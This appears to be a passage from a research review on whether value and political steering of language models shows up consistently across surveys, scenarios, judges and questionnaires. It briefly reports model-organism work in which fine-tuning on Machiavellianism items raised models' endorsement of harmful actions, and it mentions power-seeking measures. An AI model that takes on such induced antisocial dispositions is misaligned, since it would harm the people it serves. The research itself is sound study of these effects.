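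A developer could have people label a sample of the answers, then use the judge's error rates to correct the scores. Each judge needs its own error rates because models vary a lot. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma-4-26B labelled 85.9% of all the texts correctly. Such differences may partly explain why the value profiles in *STONIC* depended so much on the scorer. Chetvergov and colleagues gave the models only the names of the values, so adding definitions to the prompt might reduce the confusion.

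### If the model's values form a different pattern

A language model might also connect values differently than people do. With CAA, the fit ranged from .13 for Gemma-3-1B to .46 for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B. Larger models within a family tended to fit better, but Gemma-4-31B (.38) fit less well than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B (.41).

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT a questionnaire on 17 values under many different roles and internal interventions, then used the answers to infer a graph of which values influenced which others. When this graph predicted that steering one value would change another, the second value changed 57–74% of the time. The figure was 43–51% for a reference graph that GPT-4o produced from Schwartz's theory.

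This is some evidence that a model's own pattern better predicts the side effects of steering it. It is weaker evidence against the human circle, because GPT-4o produced the reference graph and the 17 values included traits such as breadth of interest. The measure also counted a change in either direction as a success. Values that the models' own graphs did not link to the target still changed 46–56% of the time.

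Other work suggests the difference is only partial. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived five values from text written by models and compared them with Schwartz's. Social responsibility correlated at .65 with benevolence. Risk-taking correlated at about .6 with self-direction and stimulation and at −.78 with security, a pattern much like Schwartz's opposition between openness and conservation. Rationality had no close match; its highest correlation was .47.

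If models can differ from people in this way, a good fit with the circle is still evidence that steering has captured something of a value's meaning, but a poor fit could come from the steering method, the instrument or the model itself. Zheng and colleagues are similarly cautious about their Q-sort, treating the human results as a reference for one instrument and one sample, not as a universal morality.

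Campbell and Fiske's last criterion is that values should relate to one another in the same way on every instrument. It can be applied even if the model's values don't form the circle found in people. If steering toward benevolence raises security on the PVQ, in dilemmas and in free text, the instruments agree, and the model probably connects those two values more closely than people do. If security rises only in the free text, the judge scoring that text is a more likely cause.

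## Training on survey answers and testing in scenarios

A developer can also steer a model by fine-tuning it on answers to a value survey. A good score on the same survey then shows that the model learned those answers, but not how much else changed. A second test with different content and response format gives better evidence of wider changes, because the training contained no examples of how to answer it.

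### Turning survey ratings into training data

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B on survey answers and tested them in scenarios. Their October 2026 revision replaced twenty narrow values with Schwartz's ten. The figures below come from the revision unless noted.

Their survey consists of short first-person statements about everyday habits and decisions, such as keeping promises to friends. Each model first rated the statements to give a baseline. The researchers then wrote training answers that lowered the ratings for one target value and kept the others close to the baseline. Suppose a model gives the statement about promises a 5 and one about getting rich a 2. The training data for lowering benevolence would replace the 5 with a low number and keep the 2. The researchers trained a separate LoRA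 adapter for each value.

Ratings of the target value on statements left out of training fell by an average of 2.56 points for Qwen, 2.39 for Llama and 2.26 for Falcon. Ratings of the other values moved by only 0.18, 0.56 and 0.31 points. General knowledge scores on MMLU fell by at most 2.3 percentage points, so the training didn't simply damage the models.

This shows the models did more than memorize answers, but new items in a familiar format are a fairly easy test. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a much smaller model to match how Americans answer opinion polls. The average distance between the model's answers and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on unseen questions, almost as low as on the training questions (0.12).

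### Judging conflicts on Reddit

For the second instrument, Nie and colleagues used 2,902 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model labelled each post with its main value and the verdicts that someone who held that value strongly or weakly would give. Two people rated 290 of these labels as mostly reasonable (4.1 out of 5 for the value and 4.4 for the verdicts).

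The fine-tuned model assigned probabilities to three verdicts: the poster was in the wrong, the poster was not in the wrong, and neutral. Its score rises when probability moves toward the verdict of someone who holds the value weakly (the "weak" verdict), and falls when it moves toward the opposite ("strong") verdict. The third verdict gets half credit. If training moves 10 points of probability from the "strong" verdict to the "weak" one, the score rises by 20 because it counts both changes.

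The table compares the drop in survey ratings with the gain on the Reddit posts.

| Target value | Posts | Qwen: drop / gain | Llama: drop / gain | Falcon: drop / gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 2.96 / 8.7 | 2.37 / 25.6 | 1.84 / 12.5 |
| Stimulation | 13 | 3.25 / 29.5 | 2.21 / 24.8 | 3.27 / 8.9 |
| Hedonism | 20 | 0.30 / 17.3 | 0.58 / 17.9 | 0.00 / 8.1 |
| Achievement | 95 | 2.60 / 39.6 | 3.30 / 19.2 | 3.02 / 13.7 |
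| Power | 243 | 1.86 / 5.4 | 1.57 / 7.4 | 1.50 / −0.9 |
| Security | 500 | 2.99 / 60.7 | 3.07 / 12.4 | 2.76 / 10.6 |
| Conformity | 500 | 3.13 / −3.0 | 1.88 / −2.4 | 2.32 / −3.6 |
| Tradition | 31 | 1.68 / −1.4 | 2.65 / −3.6 | 2.13 / −4.6 |
| Benevolence | 500 | 3.53 / 14.0 | 3.57 / 9.0 | 2.58 / 3.5 |
| Universalism | 500 | 3.32 / 14.6 | 2.66 / 8.2 | 3.22 / 3.6 |
| Average (gains weighted by posts) | | 2.56 / 18.3 | 2.39 / 10.5 | 2.26 / 5.0 |

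The survey and the posts both show the intended change on average, with the largest change in Qwen and the smallest in Falcon. The three models change by almost the same amount on the survey, but Qwen's gain on the posts is more than three times Falcon's.

Conformity ratings on the survey fell by about 2 to 3 points, but verdicts on the posts shifted slightly in the wrong direction in all three models. When the researchers changed the scoring rule to give the third verdict no credit, Falcon's result changed from −3.6 to +1.7, while the other two models' results stayed negative.

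The pattern was reversed for hedonism, with almost no change on the survey but gains of 8 to 18 points on the posts. This is weaker evidence because there were only 20 hedonism posts. The survey result may be just as unreliable, since it comes from 54 held-out ratings per run, compared with 540 for universalism. The models rated each statement under many wordings, so those 54 ratings may cover very few statements.

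Across the ten values, the size of the survey drop is a poor predictor of the size of the Reddit gain. The two correlate at .18 for Qwen, −.05 for Llama and .11 for Falcon, or .27, .15 and .40 without hedonism. Ten values are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer couldn't use these survey results to tell which values would transfer.

Other methods that used the same survey statements transferred even less. DPO produced average changes of −3.5 to +1.2 points, and activation vectors produced changes of −0.8 to +1.2. The researchers had chosen each vector's layer for its effect on survey ratings, much like the tuning on the PVQ in the benevolence experiments, and that effect evidently didn't carry over to the posts.

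In the first version of the study, Nie and colleagues also used the MACHIAVELLI games. They trained the models on whole value profiles, including one meant to reduce power-seeking, and compared them with models trained on their own unchanged ratings. Qwen's power-seeking fell by about 20%, but Llama's and Falcon's did not. Qwen started with the highest score, so it had the most room to improve.

### Steering with scenarios matched to survey questions

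*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* starts from ten questions in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Researchers use the answers to place countries on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (putting security first) to self-expression.

The researchers turned the questions into 600 two-option scenarios and kept half for testing. For example, the question about how important religion is in one's life became a decision about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. Each scenario's score is the probability the model gives the secular or self-expression option. Averaging these scores over the scenarios gives the model's position on the map.

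The researchers built each steering vector from pairs of texts with the same situation but opposite options, so these vectors are less likely than the benevolence vectors to encode a difference in topic. They added each vector at four layers and chose its strength to bring the model as close as possible to a target country's position.

They also wrote a detailed prompt that describes a person from the country who gives its typical survey answers. This prompt also tests transfer, because the model receives survey answers and then makes choices in scenarios. The table shows each model's distance from Vietnamese people on the map, measured with the scenarios.

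| Model | Unsteered | Detailed prompt | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 2.97 | 2.87 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.05 | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.80 | 1.53 | 1.14 |

The survey answers in the prompt brought Gemma much closer but hardly affected Qwen. Across four countries (Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam), the detailed prompt alone significantly reduced the distance in 5 of 12 combinations of model and country. Adding the vector raised this to 11 of 12, although for Gemma and Vietnam the prompt worked better without it.

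The vectors weren't very specific to their intended axes. Used without a prompt, they moved the models 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other axis for every unit along the intended one. The researchers point out that some of this movement is expected because the two axes also correlate across countries, at .47.

The researchers tried the direct survey questions only with prompts, so whether the vectors would have changed those answers is unknown. The vector results therefore show transfer from some scenarios to others in the same format, which is closer to the held-out survey test in Nie and colleagues than to their Reddit test. The prompted survey answers were hard to use because Llama refused to answer 10% of the time with a short prompt naming the country and 30% with the detailed one, and 40% of Qwen's answers were a noncommittal 5 or 6 out of 10.

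### What 65 Vietnamese participants chose

For the Vietnamese participants, the researchers correlated each person's answer to a survey question with how many times, from 0 to 3, the person chose the corresponding option in the matching scenarios. They also ran a logistic regression on the individual choices. The p-values below are corrected for testing ten questions.

| Survey question | Correlation (p) | Regression p |
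|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | .65 (<.001) | .836 |
| Respect for authority | .58 (<.001) | .897 |
| Homosexuality | .57 (<.001) | <.001 |
| Children's autonomy | .41 (.002) | .633 |
| Happiness | .20 (.191) | .632 |
| Signing petitions | .13 (.436) | .534 |
| National pride | .12 (.436) | .633 |
| Abortion | .07 (.580) | .001 |
| Priorities for the country | −.11 (.436) | .838 |
| Trust in people | −.30 (.034) | .534 |

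Direct answers predicted scenario choices for six of the ten questions under at least one test. The researchers count this as support for the scenarios, but the correlation for one of the six, the trust question, is negative. People who said that most people can be trusted tended to choose the more cautious option. At most five questions therefore support a match between direct answers and scenario choices.

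The two tests also agree on only one of the six, homosexuality. The importance of God has a correlation of .65 but a regression p-value of .836 in the same 65 people, which is odd, so the regression may not be measuring the same relationship. The correlations are easier to interpret, and four of them are clearly positive and fairly large.

### Shallow learning or a broader test

When training on a survey changes a model's survey answers but not its scenario choices, the learning may be shallow. The model may have learned to give low numbers to sentences about helping friends without changing how it weighs friendship in a dilemma. Or the scenarios may cover something broader than the survey items, so that even a real change in the surveyed value would have little effect on the scenario choices.

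Human answers can help distinguish between these explanations. In the Vietnamese sample, views about God were closely related to choices in the religious scenarios. If training changed a model's answers about God but not its choices in those scenarios, shallow learning would be the more likely cause. The scenarios for national pride contrast nationalism with cosmopolitanism, and people's pride barely predicted their choices, so a lack of transfer there would be weak evidence about the model.

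Nie and colleagues have no such human comparison, but they used the same statements and posts for all three models, which helps in a similar way. Conformity did not transfer in any of them, so the material is probably the cause. In the first version of their paper, they noted that the training statements for one form of conformity were mostly about politeness, such as saying please and thank you, while the posts involved harder questions about boundaries and keeping the peace. The statements about being dependable were much closer to the posts used to test that value, and it transferred in all three models.

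In the revised version, they also reworded statements about restraint or obedience as things a person actively does, and did the reverse for active statements. They report that this framing affects how well a value transfers, which also suggests that the content of the survey items matters.

The Security results are harder to explain by content. The survey drops were nearly the same in all three models, but the gains on the posts ranged from 10.6 points to 60.7. Falcon and Llama may have learned the value less deeply than Qwen. Their verdict probabilities may also have started closer to 0% or 100%, where the same underlying change produces a smaller gain. For example, a change that moves a verdict from 50% to 73% would move one at 95% only to 98%.

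*From Surveys to Narratives* provides more direct evidence of shallow learning. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on World Values Survey answers from ten cultures and tested how well they judged whether texts were offensive in each culture. After training, the base Llama 3.1 8B model's average score rose from 23.8 to 27.2 out of 100, but its share of invalid answers also fell, from 20% to 15%. The instruction-tuned version gave half as many invalid answers after training but still scored slightly worse (28.0, down from 30.0).

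Training on a culture's own survey answers also didn't reliably give the best results for that culture, so much of the base model's improvement may have come from learning to answer in the right format. When Adilazuarda and colleagues added examples of social norms in everyday situations, the instruction-tuned Llama improved considerably and the match between training and test culture became closer, but Qwen2.5-7B scored about the same.

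Transfer is also partial when a model is trained on scenarios and tested on a survey. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) trained a small model to choose the household robot action that fits a value named in the prompt. Its accuracy rose from 32% to 78% on new household scenarios, but only from 48% to 54% on Value Portrait. On Schwartz survey items, a measure of how far its ratings moved in the expected direction rose from 0.22 to 0.28. Some transfer was likely because the training taught the model to follow instructions about values in general, but most of the improvement was limited to the original format.

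Even strong transfer doesn't show that the model learned the intended trait. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 36 questionnaire items about Machiavellianism. The share of harmful actions the models endorsed rose from 22% to 54% in dilemmas where neither rules nor consequences justified the harm. But the models also scored higher on narcissism and psychopathy on a separate questionnaire. Models trained on narcissism items rose slightly more on psychopathy (1.20 points) than on narcissism (1.04). The training clearly changed more than questionnaire answers, but the change was closer to general antisocial behaviour than to any one trait.

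The Reddit gains could have a similar problem. If people who care little about security usually side with the poster, a model that became more lenient toward everyone would appear to value security less. When Nie and colleagues trained the models to raise values instead, the verdicts moved the other way by 0.6 to 3.6 points on average, so the gains aren't just a side effect of fine-tuning in general. To rule out a general change in leniency, a developer could take the model trained to value security less and also test it on the posts about the other nine values.

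## A fine-tuned political leaning measured on five instruments

When survey ratings and Reddit verdicts disagreed about a fine-tuned model, there was no third instrument to help determine which was misleading. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 toward the political left or right and tested it on five instruments. They wanted to know whether training on one narrow subject changes a model's politics in general, but we can also use their results to compare the instruments.

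### Training on economics and musical taste

Graham and colleagues started with 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base. A Claude model wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each. On the tax question, the right-leaning answer stresses that taxing capital discourages investment, the left-leaning one favours taxing capital and wealth because they are concentrated among the rich, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against fairness. The model's instructions asked for dry academic prose and banned any mention of parties, politicians or culture-war topics. The researchers then trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and called the trained models Econ-Right, Econ-Left and Econ-Balanced.

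The researchers trained other models on questions about music. Music-Right learned to prefer country to hip-hop, for example, and Music-Left learned the opposite. Music-Classical learned from answers by a connoisseur who thinks good taste must be cultivated. They also repeated the main experiments on Gemma-3 12B, a small open model.

### The five instruments

- **Judged open answers:** The model answers questions about ten areas, including criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. GPT-4.1 then scores the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left).
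- **Forced choice:** The model picks between a left-coded and a right-coded answer to each of 159 questions and replies with a single letter. The score is the share of left-coded picks.
- **OpinionsQA:** This set contains 1,506 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. The score is how closely the model's answers match those of Democrats, minus how closely they match those of Republicans.
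- **Political Compass Test:** The model says how strongly it agrees or disagrees with 62 statements. A website converts the answers into an economic score, from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and a social score, from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).
- **Wahl-O-Mat:** This German voting advice tool compares a respondent's views on policy statements with the positions of the political parties.

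OpinionsQA uses the probability the model gives to each option rather than a single answer. Suppose a question has three ordered options, the model puts all its probability on the first, and Democrats split evenly between the first and second. Half the model's probability would have to move one step out of a possible two to match them, so the distance is .25 and the similarity is .75. The researchers average the similarity over all questions.

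The first two instruments overlap in content because the forced-choice items are rewritten versions of the open questions. The other three use questions that people wrote for other purposes, and they don't need a language model as a judge.

### Agreement on direction

The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 on the first three instruments. The forced-choice results cover only the economics models.

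| Model | Judged answers (shift from baseline) | Forced choice (left picks) | OpinionsQA (Democrats minus Republicans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | .70 | +.047 |
| Econ-Right | −.20 | .42 | +.008 |
| Econ-Balanced | −.05 | .59 | +.034 |
| Econ-Left | +.20 | .86 | +.072 |
| Music-Right | −.22 | – | −.058 |

The first four models fall in the same order from right to left on all three instruments: Econ-Right, Econ-Balanced, the baseline and Econ-Left. Econ-Left is also to the left of Econ-Right on the Political Compass and the Wahl-O-Mat. For the judged answers and forced choices, the gap between Econ-Left and Econ-Right is far too large to be noise. The researchers give no confidence intervals for the other three instruments, but errors in all three are unlikely to be in the same direction.

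The researchers also trained versions of the economics models on plainer answers and on practical finance questions. Across all nine models, shifts in judged answers correlate with shifts in forced choices at .95. Much of this correlation comes from the wide gap between left-coded and right-coded models, so it doesn't show that the instruments would agree about two models with similar training.

### Disagreement on size

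Music-Right and Econ-Right moved almost equally far to the right in the judge's scores. On OpinionsQA, Music-Right moved 2.7 times as far as Econ-Right (a shift of −.105, against −.039). Music-Right also landed on the right-wing and authoritarian side of the Political Compass, while Econ-Right was well to the left, with an economic score of −4.00. A developer who saw only the judge's scores would conclude that the two training sets were about equally slanted.

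One possible reason is that the judge is instructed to look for implicit signals, such as an emphasis on individual responsibility, while the surveys measure positions on specific issues. Econ-Right could use the language of free markets and still take moderate positions on guns. On the 2020 gun questions in OpinionsQA, Econ-Right scored −.03 and Music-Right scored −.23.

The result also depends on the topic. The gun questions clearly separate Econ-Left (+.21) from Econ-Right (−.03), but the questions on race in America don't (.00 and +.01).

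Like other difference scores, the OpinionsQA score does not show which of the two similarities changed. Econ-Left became slightly less similar to Democrats (from .709 to .701) and much less similar to Republicans (from .662 to .628), so its score moved toward the Democrats even though its answers did not. Econ-Right became more similar to Republicans (.703), while its similarity to Democrats hardly changed.

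### Econ-Balanced and the Political Compass

On the economic axis of the Political Compass, Econ-Balanced scored −3.50 and Econ-Right −4.00. Taken literally, these scores mean that the model trained on right-leaning economics ended up further left than the one trained on balanced economics. Forced choice gives the opposite order, with Econ-Balanced picking the left option at a rate of .59 and Econ-Right at .42. The 95% intervals (.52 to .66 and .37 to .48) don't overlap, so this difference is well established, at least for this kind of question.

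The half-point difference on the Political Compass is much less certain. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of how much fine-tuning on unrelated text can move the score. The researchers trained four small open models on four political datasets, such as news articles, and four neutral ones, such as film reviews and mathematics problems. They then gave each model the test with ten prompts and several generation settings.

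Neutral training significantly changed the economic score in 11 of 16 cases, as many as political training did. Llama 3's average changed by 3.20 points after training on mathematics problems but by 0.40 after training on political questions and answers. In at least nine of the 16 neutral cases, the change was larger than the half point that separates Econ-Balanced from Econ-Right.

Kamal and colleagues probably overstate the significance of these changes, because they count every combination of prompt and settings as a separate result even though settings such as temperature made almost no difference. The models they tested were also much less capable than GPT-4.1, whose scores may be steadier. Even so, changes of several points are hard to dismiss. The reversed order of Econ-Balanced and Econ-Right may well be noise, so it is weak evidence that the two instruments measure different things.

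Kamal and colleagues argue that learning mathematics wouldn't change a person's politics, so the test may not be a valid measure of a model's political bias. They didn't test any people, though. It is also possible that neutral fine-tuning does change a model's political answers, for example by weakening earlier training that had shaped them. A different kind of test would help to tell these explanations apart, but they used only the Political Compass and 8 Values, which are both agree-or-disagree tests.

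Another measure that Graham and colleagues used distinguishes poorly between Econ-Balanced and Econ-Right. They gave the models prompts designed to elicit extreme right-wing views and scored the answers from 0 to 1. Both models scored .28, up from .09 for the baseline. On a matching set of left-wing prompts, Econ-Right rose from .11 to .31, so it had become more likely to go along with extreme views from either side. A developer who ran only the right-wing prompts could mistake this broader change for a purely right-wing shift.

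### Forced and open answers to the Political Compass

Criticism of the test's format predates these experiments. According to Kamal and colleagues, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) found that models' answers flipped when researchers forced them to choose one of the test's options, and changed again when the researchers slightly reworded the prompt or let the models answer freely. Those models are now several generations old, but the objection is as much to the method as to the models, because a forced answer may not match what a model would write for a user.

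Kamal and colleagues reused the ten prompts from that study and partly confirmed the result. Prompt wording significantly affected the economic scores of all four models, but the social score of only one. For Gemma and Mistral, the effect of fine-tuning also depended on the wording, so subtracting the unsteered model's score would not remove the wording's influence.

The results for GPT-4.1 are more favourable to forced answers, since Econ-Left and Econ-Right separated in the same direction whether they wrote freely or chose a letter. This doesn't refute the earlier criticism, which was mostly about measuring a single model's political position. A forced format could place GPT-4.1 too far to the left or right and still show correctly which way training had moved it.

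*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also reports fairly stable results from forced answers. The researchers asked 43 models to vote on bills in Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer survey questions. Their main conclusions held when they changed the wording or left out the instruction to play a voter, judge or legislator. They didn't use the Political Compass, so some of that test's instability may come from its short, general statements.

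### How option order hid a shift

In the first version of their study, Graham and colleagues always listed the right-coded option first. For the December 2026 revision, they asked every question with the options in both orders. The table shows how often each model picked the left-coded option.

| Model | Right-coded option first | Left-coded option first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | .61 | .78 | .70 |
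| Econ-Right | .23 | .62 | .42 |
| Econ-Balanced | .61 | .58 | .59 |
| Econ-Left | .84 | .87 | .86 |

Econ-Balanced seems not to have moved from the baseline when the right-coded option came first (a shift of −.01). When the left-coded option came first, it picked the left-coded answer 20 points less often than the baseline did. The average shift is −.10.

The fixed order hid this shift because training had two effects that cancelled out almost exactly. The baseline tends to pick whichever option comes first, which lowers its left picks when the right-coded option is first. Balanced training removed that tendency, which should have raised left picks in the original order, but it also made the model more likely to choose right-coded content, which lowered them.

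For Econ-Right, the fixed order had the opposite effect. It exaggerated the model's shift to the right (−.38, against −.27 after averaging) because training had strengthened its preference for the first option. Reversing the order changed its usual answer on 40% of the questions, compared with 18% for the baseline.

Econ-Right's shift is clearly real in either case. The evidence for Econ-Balanced is weaker, because its interval (.52 to .66) overlaps the baseline's (.64 to .76). But both models answered the same questions, so a paired comparison would probably be more precise than comparing the separate intervals. The judged answers also moved right in all ten areas, and three other judge models found shifts in the same direction. Econ-Balanced probably moved right, although the size of the shift is uncertain.

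Aldahoul and colleagues found that shuffling the options made little difference to all but the smallest of their 43 models. Those models were in their default state. Fine-tuning can make a model much more sensitive to order, as it did with Econ-Right, so a developer would need to repeat the check after steering.

### Which training looks stronger

The instrument can also change which training method seems to have the larger effect. Graham and colleagues rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in the plain style of a chat assistant, keeping every argument, and trained another model on them. That model's judged answers moved less than Econ-Right's (−.13 against −.20), and the researchers conclude that the plain style weakens the effect.

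In the forced-choice test, however, the model trained on plain answers picked the left-coded option less often than Econ-Right (.33, against .42). It was also slightly further right on OpinionsQA (−.002, against +.008). The forced-choice intervals overlap a little and the OpinionsQA difference is tiny, so it isn't certain that the plain answers had the stronger effect, but these results don't suggest that they had a weaker one. The judge may have been responding partly to an academic, free-market style of writing, which a single-letter answer can't show.

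The topics in a test can have a similar effect. The researchers compared fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, which put five of the training answers in the prompt. On new economics questions, the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On the ten other areas, the right-leaning prompt moved the judged answers by about −.01 on average, while fine-tuning moved them by about −.20. A developer who tested only economics would think the two methods were nearly equivalent.

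For the left-leaning examples, the difference was much smaller (+.15 for the prompt and about +.20 for fine-tuning). As with the value scorers, the exact sizes depend on the judge. The shift was larger in Econ-Left than in Econ-Right with GPT-4o as the judge, and smaller with Claude Sonnet 5.

### Conflicting results on Gemma

The instruments agree less well on Gemma. Across its 11 fine-tuned versions, the shift in judged answers correlates at .66 with the shift in forced choices. The table shows seven of these versions, with 95% intervals for the judged answers. Negative numbers are shifts to the right.

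| Model | Judged answers | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Econ-Right | −.039 (−.056 to −.021) | −.179 |
| Econ-Balanced | −.060 (−.068 to −.053) | −.065 |
| Econ-Left | +.087 (+.071 to +.103) | +.069 |
| Music-Right | −.038 (−.063 to −.014) | −.264 |
| Music-Left | +.024 (+.011 to +.038) | +.150 |
| Music-Classical | +.013 (−.006 to +.032) | −.124 |
| Food-Scientist | −.032 (−.039 to −.024) | −.023 |

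Music-Classical has the clearest conflict. Its judged answers moved slightly to the left, with an interval that includes zero, but its forced choices moved well to the right.

The small average in the judged answers combines shifts in opposite directions. Music-Classical moved left on the environment (+.14) and criminal justice (+.10) but right on cultural taste (−.08) and education (−.07). The GPT-4.1 version also moved left on the environment and right on cultural taste, so this pattern is probably more than noise. The forced-choice test could give a different total simply because it covers a different mix of topics.

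The forced-choice result may also depend on option order. The Gemma runs apparently used only the original order, with the right-coded option first. On GPT-4.1, averaging over both orders changed some shifts by about .1, which is most of Music-Classical's −.124 shift. The instruments give conflicting results, but they might not if the order were balanced.

The same problem affects the comparison between the left and right economics models. Econ-Left moved more than twice as far as Econ-Right in the judged answers, and the intervals are too far apart for this to be noise, but in the forced-choice test Econ-Right moved more than twice as far as Econ-Left. If training strengthened Econ-Right's preference for the first option, as it did on GPT-4.1, the fixed order of the options would have exaggerated its shift.

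Food-Scientist is a useful control because it was trained only on evidence-based answers about food safety. Its judged political answers still moved to the right almost as far as Econ-Right's, but in the forced-choice test it moved only about an eighth as far as Econ-Right. On this model, a small shift in judged answers isn't good evidence of political training, and forced choice seems better at distinguishing political from non-political training. The result also gives some support to the idea that non-political fine-tuning can change how political a model's answers appear on more than one instrument.

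### When the closest party stays the same

On the Wahl-O-Mat, Econ-Right's answers still matched the Greens best, while Music-Right's best matched the party furthest to the right in the German parliament. A developer who recorded only the closest party would conclude that the music training had changed the model's politics and the right-leaning economics training had not.

A model's closest party can stay the same even when its answers change a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline matches the Greens on 80% of the statements and the conservatives on 45%, and that training changes these figures to 66% and 62%. The Greens still come first, but their lead has fallen from 35 points to 4. A few more changed answers would put the conservatives first, and the model's leaning would seem to have changed suddenly. Listing the match with every party before and after training shows the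 shift much more clearly.

An overall score can also hide movement when opposite changes cancel out, as it did for Music-Classical. Aldahoul and colleagues found that many models look moderate only because strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative ones on others. If steering moved a model to the left on immigration and equally far to the right on taxes, its overall score would stay the same. Separate topic scores would show the change, but each would be less precise because it would rest on fewer questions.

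### The Political Compass and the IDRlabs test

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop this kind of spread from one topic to others. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on right-leaning answers about one topic, such as crime, and measured how far the models' positions on five other topics moved. They then repeated the training with about 5% of the neurons frozen, choosing those whose activity differed most between left-trained and right-trained models on every topic.

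Freezing these neurons reduced the spread to other topics but didn't eliminate it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the typical shift on those topics fell from .63 to .42, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Freezing randomly chosen neurons did not help.

Zhang and colleagues also used statements from the Political Compass and from the IDRlabs Ideologies Test, a shorter political questionnaire. The models responded in free text, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each response as left or right. The table shows the scores before fine-tuning.

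| Model | Political Compass | IDRlabs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −.63 | −.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −.47 | −.37 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −.40 | −.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −.14 | −.03 |

Every model scored left of centre on both tests, with Llama-3.1-8B furthest left and Llama-3.2-3B closest to the middle. The scores are a little further left on the Political Compass, but the IDRlabs test has only 29 statements, and changing one answer from left to right moves its score by .07, so most of the differences amount to no more than two or three answers.

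This is a fairly easy test of agreement because the two questionnaires differed only in their statements. The researchers replaced the usual answer options in both with the same free-text format and used the same judge. The prompt also asked for a response "reflecting a leaning perspective", and the judge had no neutral label, which may have made the models look more partisan on both tests.

The study doesn't show whether the two questionnaires agree about a steered model. After fine-tuning with the frozen neurons, Zhang and colleagues used the responses to both questionnaires only to check grammar and relevance. They explain that the questionnaires give one general stance instead of a score for each topic. That stance would still have been useful, because if freezing the neurons limits the spread of right-leaning training, the model should move less on both questionnaires than one trained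 in the ordinary way.
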